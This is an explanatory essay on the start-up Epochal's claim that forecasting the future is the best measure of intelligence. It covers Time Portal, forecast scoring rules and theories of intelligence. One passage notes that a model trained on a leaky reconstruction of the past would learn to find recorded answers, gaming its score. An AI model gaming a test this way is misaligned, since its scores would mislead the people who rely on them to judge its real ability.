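# Epochal's thesis that predicting the future is the best measure of intelligence

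## Epochal, its founders and what they claim

Three co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched the artificial intelligence company Epochal on 24 November 2026. They state their thesis as "We believe the best measure of intelligence is the ability to predict the future". They want to build AI that forecasts real events better than people do, and they propose to train it on history by giving a model only information from before a past date and having it forecast what happened next.

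Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is a set of tools that lets an AI system search and read the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the last thirty years. Developers can already try it. 东方财富网's *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, notes that Time Portal makes no forecasts itself. Epochal plans to train a forecasting model on this archive but had not released any forecasting model by early December 2026.

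In 2025, Musk said nearly the same thing as Epochal's thesis while promoting the results of xAI's model Grok 4 on FutureX, a test that scores AI systems on questions about future events. *foresight is not intelligence* (2025), a blog post disputing the remark, quotes it as "the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence". Epochal's three founders all worked at xAI at the time. It is unclear whether they got the idea from Musk or he got it from them.

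### The complaint about today's models

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It gets this ability from pre-training, in which engineers run an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

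A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. It usually falls some months before the model's release, but it can be much earlier. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930, so the Second World War is in its future. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable each description was under the model. The descriptions became more improbable for events after the cutoff, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the curve levelled off.

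Epochal objects that ordinary pre-training mixes text from all periods together. A newspaper from the week before Lehman Brothers failed goes into the same pile as a history of the crash from ten years later, and the procedure never separates what people knew on a given day from what they found out afterwards. *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), a long article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports the founders' view that today's AI has read almost everything and lived through almost nothing. People, by contrast, have to choose before they know the result, according to the summary of the company's argument in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026). *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) also distinguishes knowing past events from anticipating future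 ones.

Despite this complaint, language models do practise predicting, since pre-training is prediction repeated trillions of times. But they predict the next word of a document, and the writer of that document often knew how the story ended. A model can become extremely good at this without ever having to estimate the probability that a particular bank will fail by Friday. Because the training data mixes periods, past events are also a poor test of forecasting. Asking such a model to "forecast" the 2008 financial crisis tests its memory. 雷峰网's *xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」*, another Chinese technology report, makes this point with the same example.

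### The founders and the money

Guodong Zhang, the chief executive, studied information engineering at Zhejiang University and moved to the University of Toronto in 2017 for a master's degree and then a doctorate. 量子位 describes his research there as work on training and optimising neural networks, and lists internships at Microsoft Research Asia, Google Brain and DeepMind. 雷峰网 instead highlights his work on uncertainty estimation, which means getting an AI system to judge correctly how sure it should be. Forecasters need that skill, and this work is the closest thing to a forecasting background in any of the three biographies. At xAI, Zhang reported directly to Musk, ran pre-training for the Grok models and led the coding tool Grok Code and the image and video product Grok Imagine.

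Zihang Dai earned an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then joined Google Brain in 2020. Dai's best-known work dates from 2019 and was done with Yang Zhilin, who later founded the Chinese AI lab Moonshot. Their Transformer-XL overcame the fixed limit on how much text a transformer could take into account, and their XLNet for a while outperformed BERT, Google's widely used language model, on a number of language tasks.

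Manuel Kroiss came from DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaStar, a system that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Epochal's training plan depends on the same method, with forecasts in place of game moves. At xAI, Kroiss looked after pre-training infrastructure and worked with Zhang on coding models.

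All three were listed as founders when Musk announced xAI in July 2023. In February 2026 Musk merged the company into SpaceX and reorganised its teams. Zhang took over Imagine, and Kroiss took over coding models and machine-learning infrastructure. According to 量子位, the new arrangement lasted about a month, with Zhang and Dai leaving in the same week and reports of Kroiss's departure following less than two weeks later. Every co-founder of xAI has now left, Constantin reports, and one of them, Igor Babuschkin, raised $1.1 billion in August for his own start-up, River AI.

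Epochal has far less than that, as far as anyone outside knows. Bloomberg reported that Zhang is putting $100 million of his own money into the company. According to Вакаренко's (2026) account of the Bloomberg story, *Засновники xAI запустили стартап, який має передбачати майбутнє*, the figure comes from an unnamed source, and an Epochal representative declined to discuss funding. 东方财富网 writes that Zhang will invest the money, whereas Le Monde Informatique writes that he already has, and adds that the company has announced no other investor.

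The team includes former employees of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members Epochal has named include Alex Bocharoff, a machine-learning engineer who worked at Cloudflare and xAI, and Frank Luan, who led xAI's work on scaling up its data. Their experience suits Time Portal, which is above all a very large crawling, storage and search project. The team built it in 90 days, and Zhang calls it a warm-up.

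It is a warm-up for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, meant to help people make decisions based on forecasts. Вакаренко contrasts this with existing companies that forecast particular outcomes or kinds of behaviour, whereas Epochal wants one general model for all of them.

### How forecasters keep score

A *forecasting question* is a question about a future event, with a deadline and rules written in advance for deciding the answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses the sample question of whether the Democrats will win the next election. No one could grade an answer to that question as worded, because it doesn't specify which election or whether winning one chamber of Congress counts. A question's *resolution* is the moment when the answer becomes known and somebody records it.

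Many such questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays one dollar if the Democrats win trades at 62 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of a win at roughly 62%. Epochal drew its test questions from two of these markets, Kalshi and Polymarket.

Most of the AI systems that answer these questions are *agents*. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a search engine. It sends a query, then uses the results to select its next step. A forecasting agent's final step is to output a probability.

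To grade the probability, researchers most often use the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared gap between them, averaged over all *N* questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster with no information can guarantee a score of 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

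A Brier score of zero is usually unattainable. A forecaster who says 80% about many events, exactly 80% of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but still has an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Other questions are very easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record is unimpressive. A Brier score therefore means little unless one knows which questions it came from, and comparisons between forecasters are only valid on a shared set of questions.

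### Four claims in one thesis

Epochal presents its thesis as a single idea. It contains at least four claims, and they can fail separately:

1. Forecasting measures intelligence, and does so better than any other test.
2. Engineers can rebuild the past without its endings.
3. A model can learn foresight by forecasting its way through that rebuilt past.
4. Superhuman forecasting would change almost every industry.

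Epochal could be wrong about the best measure of intelligence and still build an excellent forecaster, just as someone can build a fine chess program without believing that chess is the essence of thought. Errors in its reconstruction of the past would matter much more. If the reconstruction reveals how events turned out, a model rewarded for correct predictions will learn to find the answers there, which will raise its scores but won't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

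Epochal's evidence concerns how faithfully Time Portal reconstructs the past. The company ran forecasting agents on 347 live market questions, repeated the exercise through Time Portal weeks later, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the errors of the two runs. This was Epochal's test of its own product, and it did not measure whether any model got better at forecasting. It also did not address what a model remembers from pre-training, a problem that 雷峰网 considers still unsolved.

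雷峰网 calls Epochal's Time Portal the industry's first true point-in-time environment for agents. That claim is too broad, because FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, was already having agents use a frozen copy of the web to forecast questions whose answers were known. Its benchmark, *Bench to the Future*, is in its third edition and holds 1,907 questions, each with tens of thousands of pages that the company collected before the answer came out. Time Portal's scope does seem new. It offers more than a trillion pages and lets the user pick the date, whereas FutureSearch's method needs a separate collection of pages for every question.

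Epochal has so far published an argument, but no results, for its claim that a model can learn foresight this way. The argument starts from programming, where models improved quickly because a computer can run code and check at once whether it works. Forecasts usually can't be checked so quickly, since the answer can take months or years to arrive. The outcomes of past events are already known, however, so forecasts of them can be checked immediately. Epochal's slogan for this is "time as the universal verifier". The hope is reasonable, but outcomes give much noisier feedback than software tests, because a sensible 80% forecast still looks wrong one time in five.

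In its launch post, Epochal bases its claim about intelligence on the premise that predicting the future takes a deep understanding of the real world. Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, argued against that premise a few weeks before Epochal appeared. In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, Recht (2026) accepts that someone who understands a system should be able to predict it over some reasonable horizon. But he says the converse is provably false, so good predictions do not show that the predictor understands anything. If Recht is right, a high forecasting score is weaker evidence of intelligence than Epochal's thesis requires.

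The claim about industry rests on one line from the company's statement, that every decision is a prediction. Alexander reported in November 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, so part of what Epochal promises already exists, and any upheaval that follows from forecasts of that quality should begin to show whether or not Epochal releases a model. But decisions tend to need conditional forecasts. A company considering a price cut wants to know what its sales would be if it cut the price and what they would be if it didn't, and only one of those two futures will happen. Alexander puts conditional forecasts at the top of a list of things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

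## Is intelligence the ability to predict?

People use the word "prediction" for at least three tasks. A language model does *next-word prediction* when it continues a text. A robot's software does *next-state prediction* when it computes where a cup will end up if the arm pushes it. An economist who puts the chance of a recession this year at 30% is doing *event forecasting*, which means giving probabilities to dated events in the world.

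Epochal uses "prediction" to mean forecasting events. Most of the theory that seems to support its thesis is about predicting the next word or state, so it supports the thesis only if its results also hold for forecasting events. The tasks differ in how long the answer takes to arrive, and an event may also depend on choices that nobody has made yet.

Epochal's reasoning starts from how people learn. In 雷峰网's account, human wisdom grows when people predict on incomplete information, turn out to be wrong and correct themselves. That is plausible, but it supports prediction as a way to train a mind, not as a way to measure one. Pianists, for example, improve by practising scales but aren't ranked by how well they play them. Showing that prediction measures intelligence requires a closer link between the two, and the closest one comes from mathematics.

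### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how a reasoner with unlimited computing power should predict the next item in any sequence. His method is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the principle with a typical IQ question. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. People reject 58 because the formula is needlessly complicated.

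Solomonoff made "simple" exact by treating every explanation as a computer program that prints a sequence of bits. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. The probability of a sequence that begins with *x* is then the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*, where *U* is the computer that runs them:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

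To predict whether the next bit will be a 1, the reasoner takes the weight of the programs that have matched everything so far and print a 1 next, and divides it by the weight of all the programs that have matched everything so far:

$$M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

Every new bit eliminates the programs that got it wrong, and the shortest survivors come to dominate the forecast.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on how wrong this method can be. Suppose that some process μ, which a computer could simulate, sets the true probability of each next bit. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. Then the expected squared gaps between the method's probabilities and the true ones, added up over an endless sequence, have a finite total:

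$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+c$$

Here x_{<t} is everything seen before step *t*, and *c* is a constant that depends only on *U*. If a 1,000-bit program describes the process, the total is at most about 347, ignoring *c*. Because the total is finite and the sequence never ends, the gaps must shrink towards zero.

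Each squared gap is also the amount by which the method's expected Brier score exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true probability. For events with an 80% chance, forecasting 70% instead of 80% raises the expected score from 0.16 to 0.17, a difference of 0.1 squared. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method will learn to give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, not that anyone can predict how the coin will land.

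This is serious support for the idea that general prediction requires general intelligence. A single method that starts with no knowledge of any subject learns every pattern a computer could generate. In principle it can forecast events too, because one could encode all the world's news as a stream of bits, which would include the outcomes of elections and wars.

The theorem has very little practical use for event forecasters. No computer can calculate *M* exactly, and the limit grows with the complexity of the process. If describing whatever generates the news takes a billion bits, the limit is about 347 million. The squared gap on one bit can't exceed 1, so the method could be as wrong as possible on each of the first 347 million bits and stay within the limit. The total also covers every bit in the stream, and the outcomes of important events are a tiny fraction of them, so a predictor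 could do very well on the whole stream and badly on those outcomes.

Epochal's thesis also differs from Solomonoff's theory in how it treats learning speed. Solomonoff's total counts the mistakes a predictor makes while learning, so a low total indicates fast learning. The Brier score of a finished forecasting model doesn't measure how much practice the model needed.

### Compression and the detective novel

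Good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. A compression program that predicts its data better produces a smaller file, because it can store a symbol to which it gave probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol given probability one half takes one bit, and a symbol given probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by Matt Mahoney to use text compression in place of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. When they wrote, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, and people, drawing on their knowledge of the world, could manage about 1. Large language models have since gone below 1. Legg and Hutter also note that a young child knows a great deal about how to handle the world, but almost none of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

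*Solomonoff's Treasure*, a blog essay on the history of the idea that compression is intelligence, describes a hypothetical world with no randomness in the next token. A perfect model there could predict the future and rebuild a whole article from a short prompt. Next-word prediction and event forecasting would be nearly the same task in that world, but they differ in the real one because most documents about an election result are written after the election.

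Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the case for next-word prediction in 2023. His example is a detective novel, cut off just before the last page names the murderer. To predict the name well, a reader has to follow the plot, remember the clues and understand the characters' motives. Sutskever is right that this would take understanding, and the example explains why a program trained only to continue text might learn so much else. But the novelist planted enough clues for an attentive reader to find the answer, which nobody does for an event forecaster. In the month before a close election, there may be no clues that settle who will win, however well a forecaster understands them.

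### Brains and world models

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience after inventing the PalmPilot, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that prediction is the main job of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. In his theory, called the memory-prediction framework, the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what a person will sense next. Hawkins asks readers to imagine that someone has secretly moved the knob on their front door by an inch. Readers would notice as soon as they reached for it. Since nobody goes through a mental checklist of doorknob positions, Hawkins concludes that the brain must have been predicting what the hand would feel.

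Neuroscientists have developed a related and more detailed theory, predictive processing. In Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual system, higher areas send predictions down to lower areas, and the lower areas send back only the part of the signal that the predictions missed. After training on photographs of natural scenes, some of the model's artificial neurons behaved like real cells whose responses had been hard to explain.

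Even if these theories are correct, they describe next-state prediction over fractions of a second, which every healthy brain does, including an infant's when it reaches for a toy. People differ enormously in how well they forecast events, and superforecasters, whose records in forecasting tournaments are consistently among the best, are rare. An ability that infants and superforecasters share can't explain why some people forecast events better than others, so the neuroscience gives no reason to rank minds by their event forecasts.

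Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, also puts prediction at the centre of intelligence but doubts that next-word prediction will lead to human-level AI. The design he published in 2022 has a *world model*, a component that predicts what state will follow from each action the system might take. A second component rates how bad each predicted state would be, and a third searches for the actions with the best predicted result. LeCun and Sutskever therefore agree that prediction underlies intelligence but disagree about which kind. In LeCun's design, the world model also isn't enough by itself, because the system would have no basis for choosing one action over another if nothing rated the predicted states.

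### Intelligence as success in acting

Legg and Hutter build their whole definition around action. They looked through definitions by psychologists and found that most involve an individual who deals with surroundings it doesn't fully know and succeeds at something. They reduced this to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

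$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

An agent is any rule π that picks the next action based on everything seen and done so far. An environment μ returns an observation and a reward after each action, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) applies Occam's razor again by making simpler environments count for more, though an intelligent agent must also do reasonably well in many complex ones.

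In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The game is a simple case of event forecasting, since the player's action is a forecast and the reward depends on its accuracy. Event forecasting is therefore one family of environments among the infinitely many that Legg and Hutter's definition covers.

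In most of the others, prediction helps only as far as it leads to better actions. Legg and Hutter describe an environment so complex that an agent has almost no hope of predicting what it will see next, yet the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine exactly what the board will look like after any move, so a perfect next-state predictor is trivial to write, but a program that uses it could still play terribly.

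Prediction plays a large part in AIXI, the best possible agent, which exists only on paper because no computer could run it. AIXI weighs every environment consistent with its experience, much as Solomonoff's method weighs programs. It then predicts what would follow from each possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Without these predictions it would have no basis for choosing, but its score comes entirely from the rewards it collects.

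The blog post *foresight is not intelligence* makes a similar point with a weather oracle that forecasts perfectly and never does anything. It compares judging intelligence by prediction to judging athletes by their eyesight. A defender of Epochal could reply that prediction is the hard part, and that anyone with a reliable oracle could work out what to do. That is nearly true for a gambler, because the right bet follows from the odds and the probability. It is much less true for a general or an engineer, who has to think of the options before anyone can forecast their results.

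### Skill, and the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and treats skill itself as merely what the process produces. Leaving out the technical details, a system's intelligence is an average over many tasks of

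$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knew about the task before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires behaviour that the simplest rule fitting the training examples wouldn't produce. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and had less experience is more intelligent.

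Chollet divides by practice because developers can increase a program's skill just by giving it more practice. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has encountered along with a good response, then handles each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. The program would understand almost nothing, but with unlimited training data it could master any video game. A real example is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of *Dota 2* and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

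Chollet makes a related point about chess. People once assumed that a program would need planning and abstract thought to play chess well, because humans need them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997 without anything resembling general thought. Epochal similarly assumes that accurate forecasting takes deep understanding of the world, and this assumption could also turn out to be wrong.

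Chollet disagrees with the compression argument. He says that generalising means being ready for future uncertainty, which can require keeping information that the shortest summary of the past would throw away. Suppose a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the short rule fails, but a longer program that keeps both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

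Chollet recommends that a test of intelligence be one nobody can practise for in advance. Epochal's plan seems to conflict with this, because an archive of thirty years of the web can yield an enormous number of practice questions. A high forecasting score after training on them might show only that the model has seen many similar questions.

Live forecasting does meet one of Chollet's requirements unusually well, though. Chollet wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers know beforehand, and no developer can know the result of an election that hasn't taken place. The questions are only partly new, since one about next month's interest-rate decision resembles hundreds of earlier ones. But Epochal could answer much of the objection by reporting how quickly a model's forecasts improve with each resolved question in an unfamiliar field, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

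Chollet doesn't present the definition as the only true one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter partly agree with Chollet. They write that handling a difficult problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence lies in adapting quickly. Customers may reasonably want accurate forecasts without caring how much practice went into them. That is a good reason to build a forecaster, but it doesn't support the claim that the forecaster's score measures intelligence.

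### Proofs, inventions and lookup tables

Proving a theorem takes intelligence but doesn't look like forecasting. Long before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, many mathematicians would have bet heavily that it was true. Making that bet would have taken good judgement, but it wouldn't have brought them any closer to a proof.

One reply is that perfect prediction can be turned into proof, provided that somebody knows which questions to ask. Imagine a predictor that always answers correctly when asked whether a theorem has a valid proof shorter than 1,000 symbols that begins with a given string of symbols. One could try each possible first symbol, keep one that works, and move on to the second. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, at most 50,000 questions would produce the complete proof. This defends a thesis about prediction in general, but not one about event forecasting,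 because these are questions of logic without dates, very different from those people trade on Kalshi or Polymarket. A predictor that was right only 99% of the time would also probably go wrong within the first few hundred answers.

Designing a machine depends partly on prediction. An engineer constantly predicts whether a part will bend or overheat, and a better predictor would reject bad designs sooner, but someone still has to come up with the designs.

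Another objection is that a forecaster could predict perfectly without thinking. A table listing the outcomes of future events would earn a perfect Brier score of zero, but nobody would call it intelligent. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle raised similar objections to the Turing test, and Legg and Hutter point out that these objections apply to nearly any test that measures only behaviour. Legg and Hutter don't mind how a system works internally, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments.

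The objection is mostly theoretical when applied to the Turing test, because a table of good replies to every possible conversation would be impossibly large. But a table of yes-or-no outcomes can be tiny. The answers to the 347 market questions that Epochal used to test Time Portal fit into 44 bytes. Anyone can write such a table after the events have happened, and a language model that remembers the news already contains something like one. Before the events happen, only an excellent forecaster could write it, and the intelligence would then belong to that forecaster. The objection is therefore strong against tests on past events but has little force against forecasts of undecided ones.

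### A mathematician and a weather model

A brilliant mathematician might forecast elections badly because she never reads polls and is always too confident in her favourite candidate. Most people would still call her highly intelligent. If an intelligence test ranked her below an average political journalist, they would conclude that the test was flawed.

GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now, and repeats this step to forecast ten days ahead. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. But it can only forecast weather, so by Legg and Hutter's definition it would rank very low, as Deep Blue does. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have brought rewards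 ranks above Deep Blue by their definition, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Intelligence could instead be defined as the ability to forecast many different kinds of events. That would exclude GraphCast, which forecasts only the weather, and it fits Epochal's plan for a general model. But this definition is more plausible only because it requires breadth, as Legg and Hutter do with their "wide range of environments", and forecasting many kinds of events is only one way to show breadth. It also doesn't account for the mathematician, whose talent isn't tested by any forecasting question.

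A forecasting test also has a ceiling. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out an argument that small errors build up as a prediction reaches further ahead, while the computation needed for an exact simulation grows exponentially, so beyond some point more intelligence helps very little. Part of any outcome is irreducibly uncertain, meaning no forecaster could have known it from the information available at the time. Two systems at this limit would get the same expected score, even if one could also prove theorems far beyond the other's ability.

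### From "involves" to "best measure"

To get from the modest claim that intelligence involves prediction to the claim that forecasting is its best measure, one has to accept four premises:

1. An intelligent agent can't do without prediction of some kind.
2. Predicting words, predicting states and forecasting events draw on largely the same ability.
3. Nothing can forecast a wide range of undecided events well without being intelligent.
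4. A forecasting score captures more of intelligence than any other test or set of tests.

The first claim is close to certain for any agent that has to plan, as AIXI and LeCun's design both illustrate. The second is doubtful because people forecast events badly even though their brains predict well, but only evidence on whether forecasting scores track other abilities can settle it. Recht rejects the third because he thinks good predictions don't prove understanding, and the history of computer chess gives some reason to agree. The third claim is much more believable when the predictions cover many subjects and events that are still undecided than it would be for weather forecasts or questions about the past.

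The fourth premise is the weakest, and the word "best" depends on it. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which one would measure with a sprint, a swim, a marathon and sit-ups. The results would correlate, but nobody would use the sprint alone. Likewise, a set of tests that included event forecasting, proofs, designs and unfamiliar puzzles would contain all the information in the forecasting score, plus whatever the other tests added. Forecasting alone could match it only if they added nothing, and Epochal has published no comparison that suggests this.

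## What a forecasting score does and does not measure

Whether a forecasting score can measure intelligence depends on what makes the score rise or fall. Better reasoning improves it, but so do a better search engine, looking up a market price, and good luck.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the score is the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, and lower is better, forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating. For an event with a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

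Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, removes the incentive. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when *p* equals *q*. For the 70% event, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Forecasts of 50% and 90% are both off by 0.2, so both have an expected score of 0.25.

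The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is again better, and 70% is again the best answer, but the two rules penalise mistakes differently:

| Stated probability (true chance 70%) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 |

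The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and the penalty has no upper limit. Someone who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a logarithmic score of 4.6. At 99.9%, the logarithmic score would be 6.9. The blogger accelxr warns in *Automated Oracle*, a survey of AI forecasting systems, that one such mistake can dominate the score on a small test.

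The Brier score has the opposite weakness, since it barely penalizes errors about rare events. Forecasting 5% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.0016 to the expected score, as much as forecasting 54% when the true probability is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error nearly eight times as heavily as the second. An insurer would probably prefer the logarithmic score, because forecasting 5% instead of 1% means expecting five times as many disasters.

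### Murphy's three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts. First, sort the forecasts into groups that state the same probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ forecasts, all stating *f*ₖ, and the event happens in a share ōₖ of them. Across all *N* questions, the event happens in a share ō. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

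Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and here does not refer to a question's answer becoming known. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, giving a probability of 80% on half of them and 20% on the other half. Of the 50 events given 80%, 35 happen (70%), and of the 50 given 20%, 5 happen (10%). Every forecast is 10 points too high, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Across all 100 questions, 40% of the events happen, and each group's rate is 30 points from that average, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16.

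If the forecaster had said 70% and 10% instead, the reliability term would have been zero and the score 0.15. A forecaster who said 40% for every question would also have been perfectly calibrated, but with zero resolution and a score of 0.24. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of how much a forecaster knows.

### Irreducible uncertainty

Murphy's uncertainty term is easy to confuse with irreducible uncertainty, but it would be 0.24 in this example even if every outcome had been obvious in advance to a well-informed person. Irreducible uncertainty is the average score of a perfect forecaster. It equals the average of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability given by the best possible use of the available information.

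If the events in the example really had chances of 70% and 10%, that floor would be the average of 0.21 and 0.09, which is 0.15. But perhaps a better forecaster could have identified most of the 15 events in the first group that didn't happen, in which case the floor would be lower. We can't tell which is true from a list of outcomes, because we see only one outcome for each event.

Researchers can estimate an event's true chance in a simulation by replaying the same situation many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran 15 cities in Micropolis, the open-source release of the original *SimCity*, and paused each at two points. From each pause they replayed the future 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster strikes in 300 of the replays, its true chance is about 30%, and the researchers can score a forecast by the squared difference between it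 and that chance alone. This removes both the irreducible uncertainty and the luck of a single outcome from the score. On questions with true chances between 5% and 95%, 23 of the 24 language models they tested did better than a constant forecast of 50%, but only 17 did better than the base rate, which is how often the same event happened in the other cities.

The method slightly overstates the models' errors. The replays start from the complete state of the simulated city, but the models read only a written report about it, so even a model that used the report perfectly might not reach zero error.

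Nobody can replay real events, so nobody knows how much forecasts of them could improve. Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that unavoidable error is high in geopolitical forecasting and that trained people are already near the limit of accuracy. If they are right, Epochal's measure would stop working just above the level of trained people, which is where the company wants to use it.

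Scores are already close together near the top. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) put one set of 200 questions to both the general public and superforecasters. The public's median forecast scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' scored 0.096. That gap is about a fifth of the gap between the public and a forecaster who always says 50%.

### What else feeds a score

An AI system's forecasting score can depend more on its access to information than on anything else. accelxr reports that the AIA Forecaster, an AI system that searches the web, scored 0.100 on a set of live market questions. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% every time. Knowledge from training helps too. Lee and colleagues gave their 24 models 206 statements about how Micropolis works and asked which were true. Models that judged more statements correctly also forecast Micropolis cities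 better, even after the researchers controlled for general capability, though this did not hold for rare events.

Some of the information given to forecasters is itself a forecast. In 2024 Karger and colleagues told some models the current crowd forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. This improved the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on those questions from 0.133 to 0.107. On questions built from public datasets, which had no crowd forecast, the model scored 0.138 either way. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters on ForecastBench that had scored worse on market questions than the price they were given, and none that clearly beat it. A program that repeated the price, with no analysis of the events, would have scored better than all 442.

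Developers can also improve a model's score by running it several times on the same question and averaging the answers, which cancels some of the random error. accelxr describes an experiment in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models were about as accurate as a human crowd's, although several of the models performed close to chance on their own. Developers can also fix calibration afterwards, with a formula that stretches or shrinks all of a model's probabilities to fit its past record. This helps customers, but it doesn't improve the model's understanding of events.

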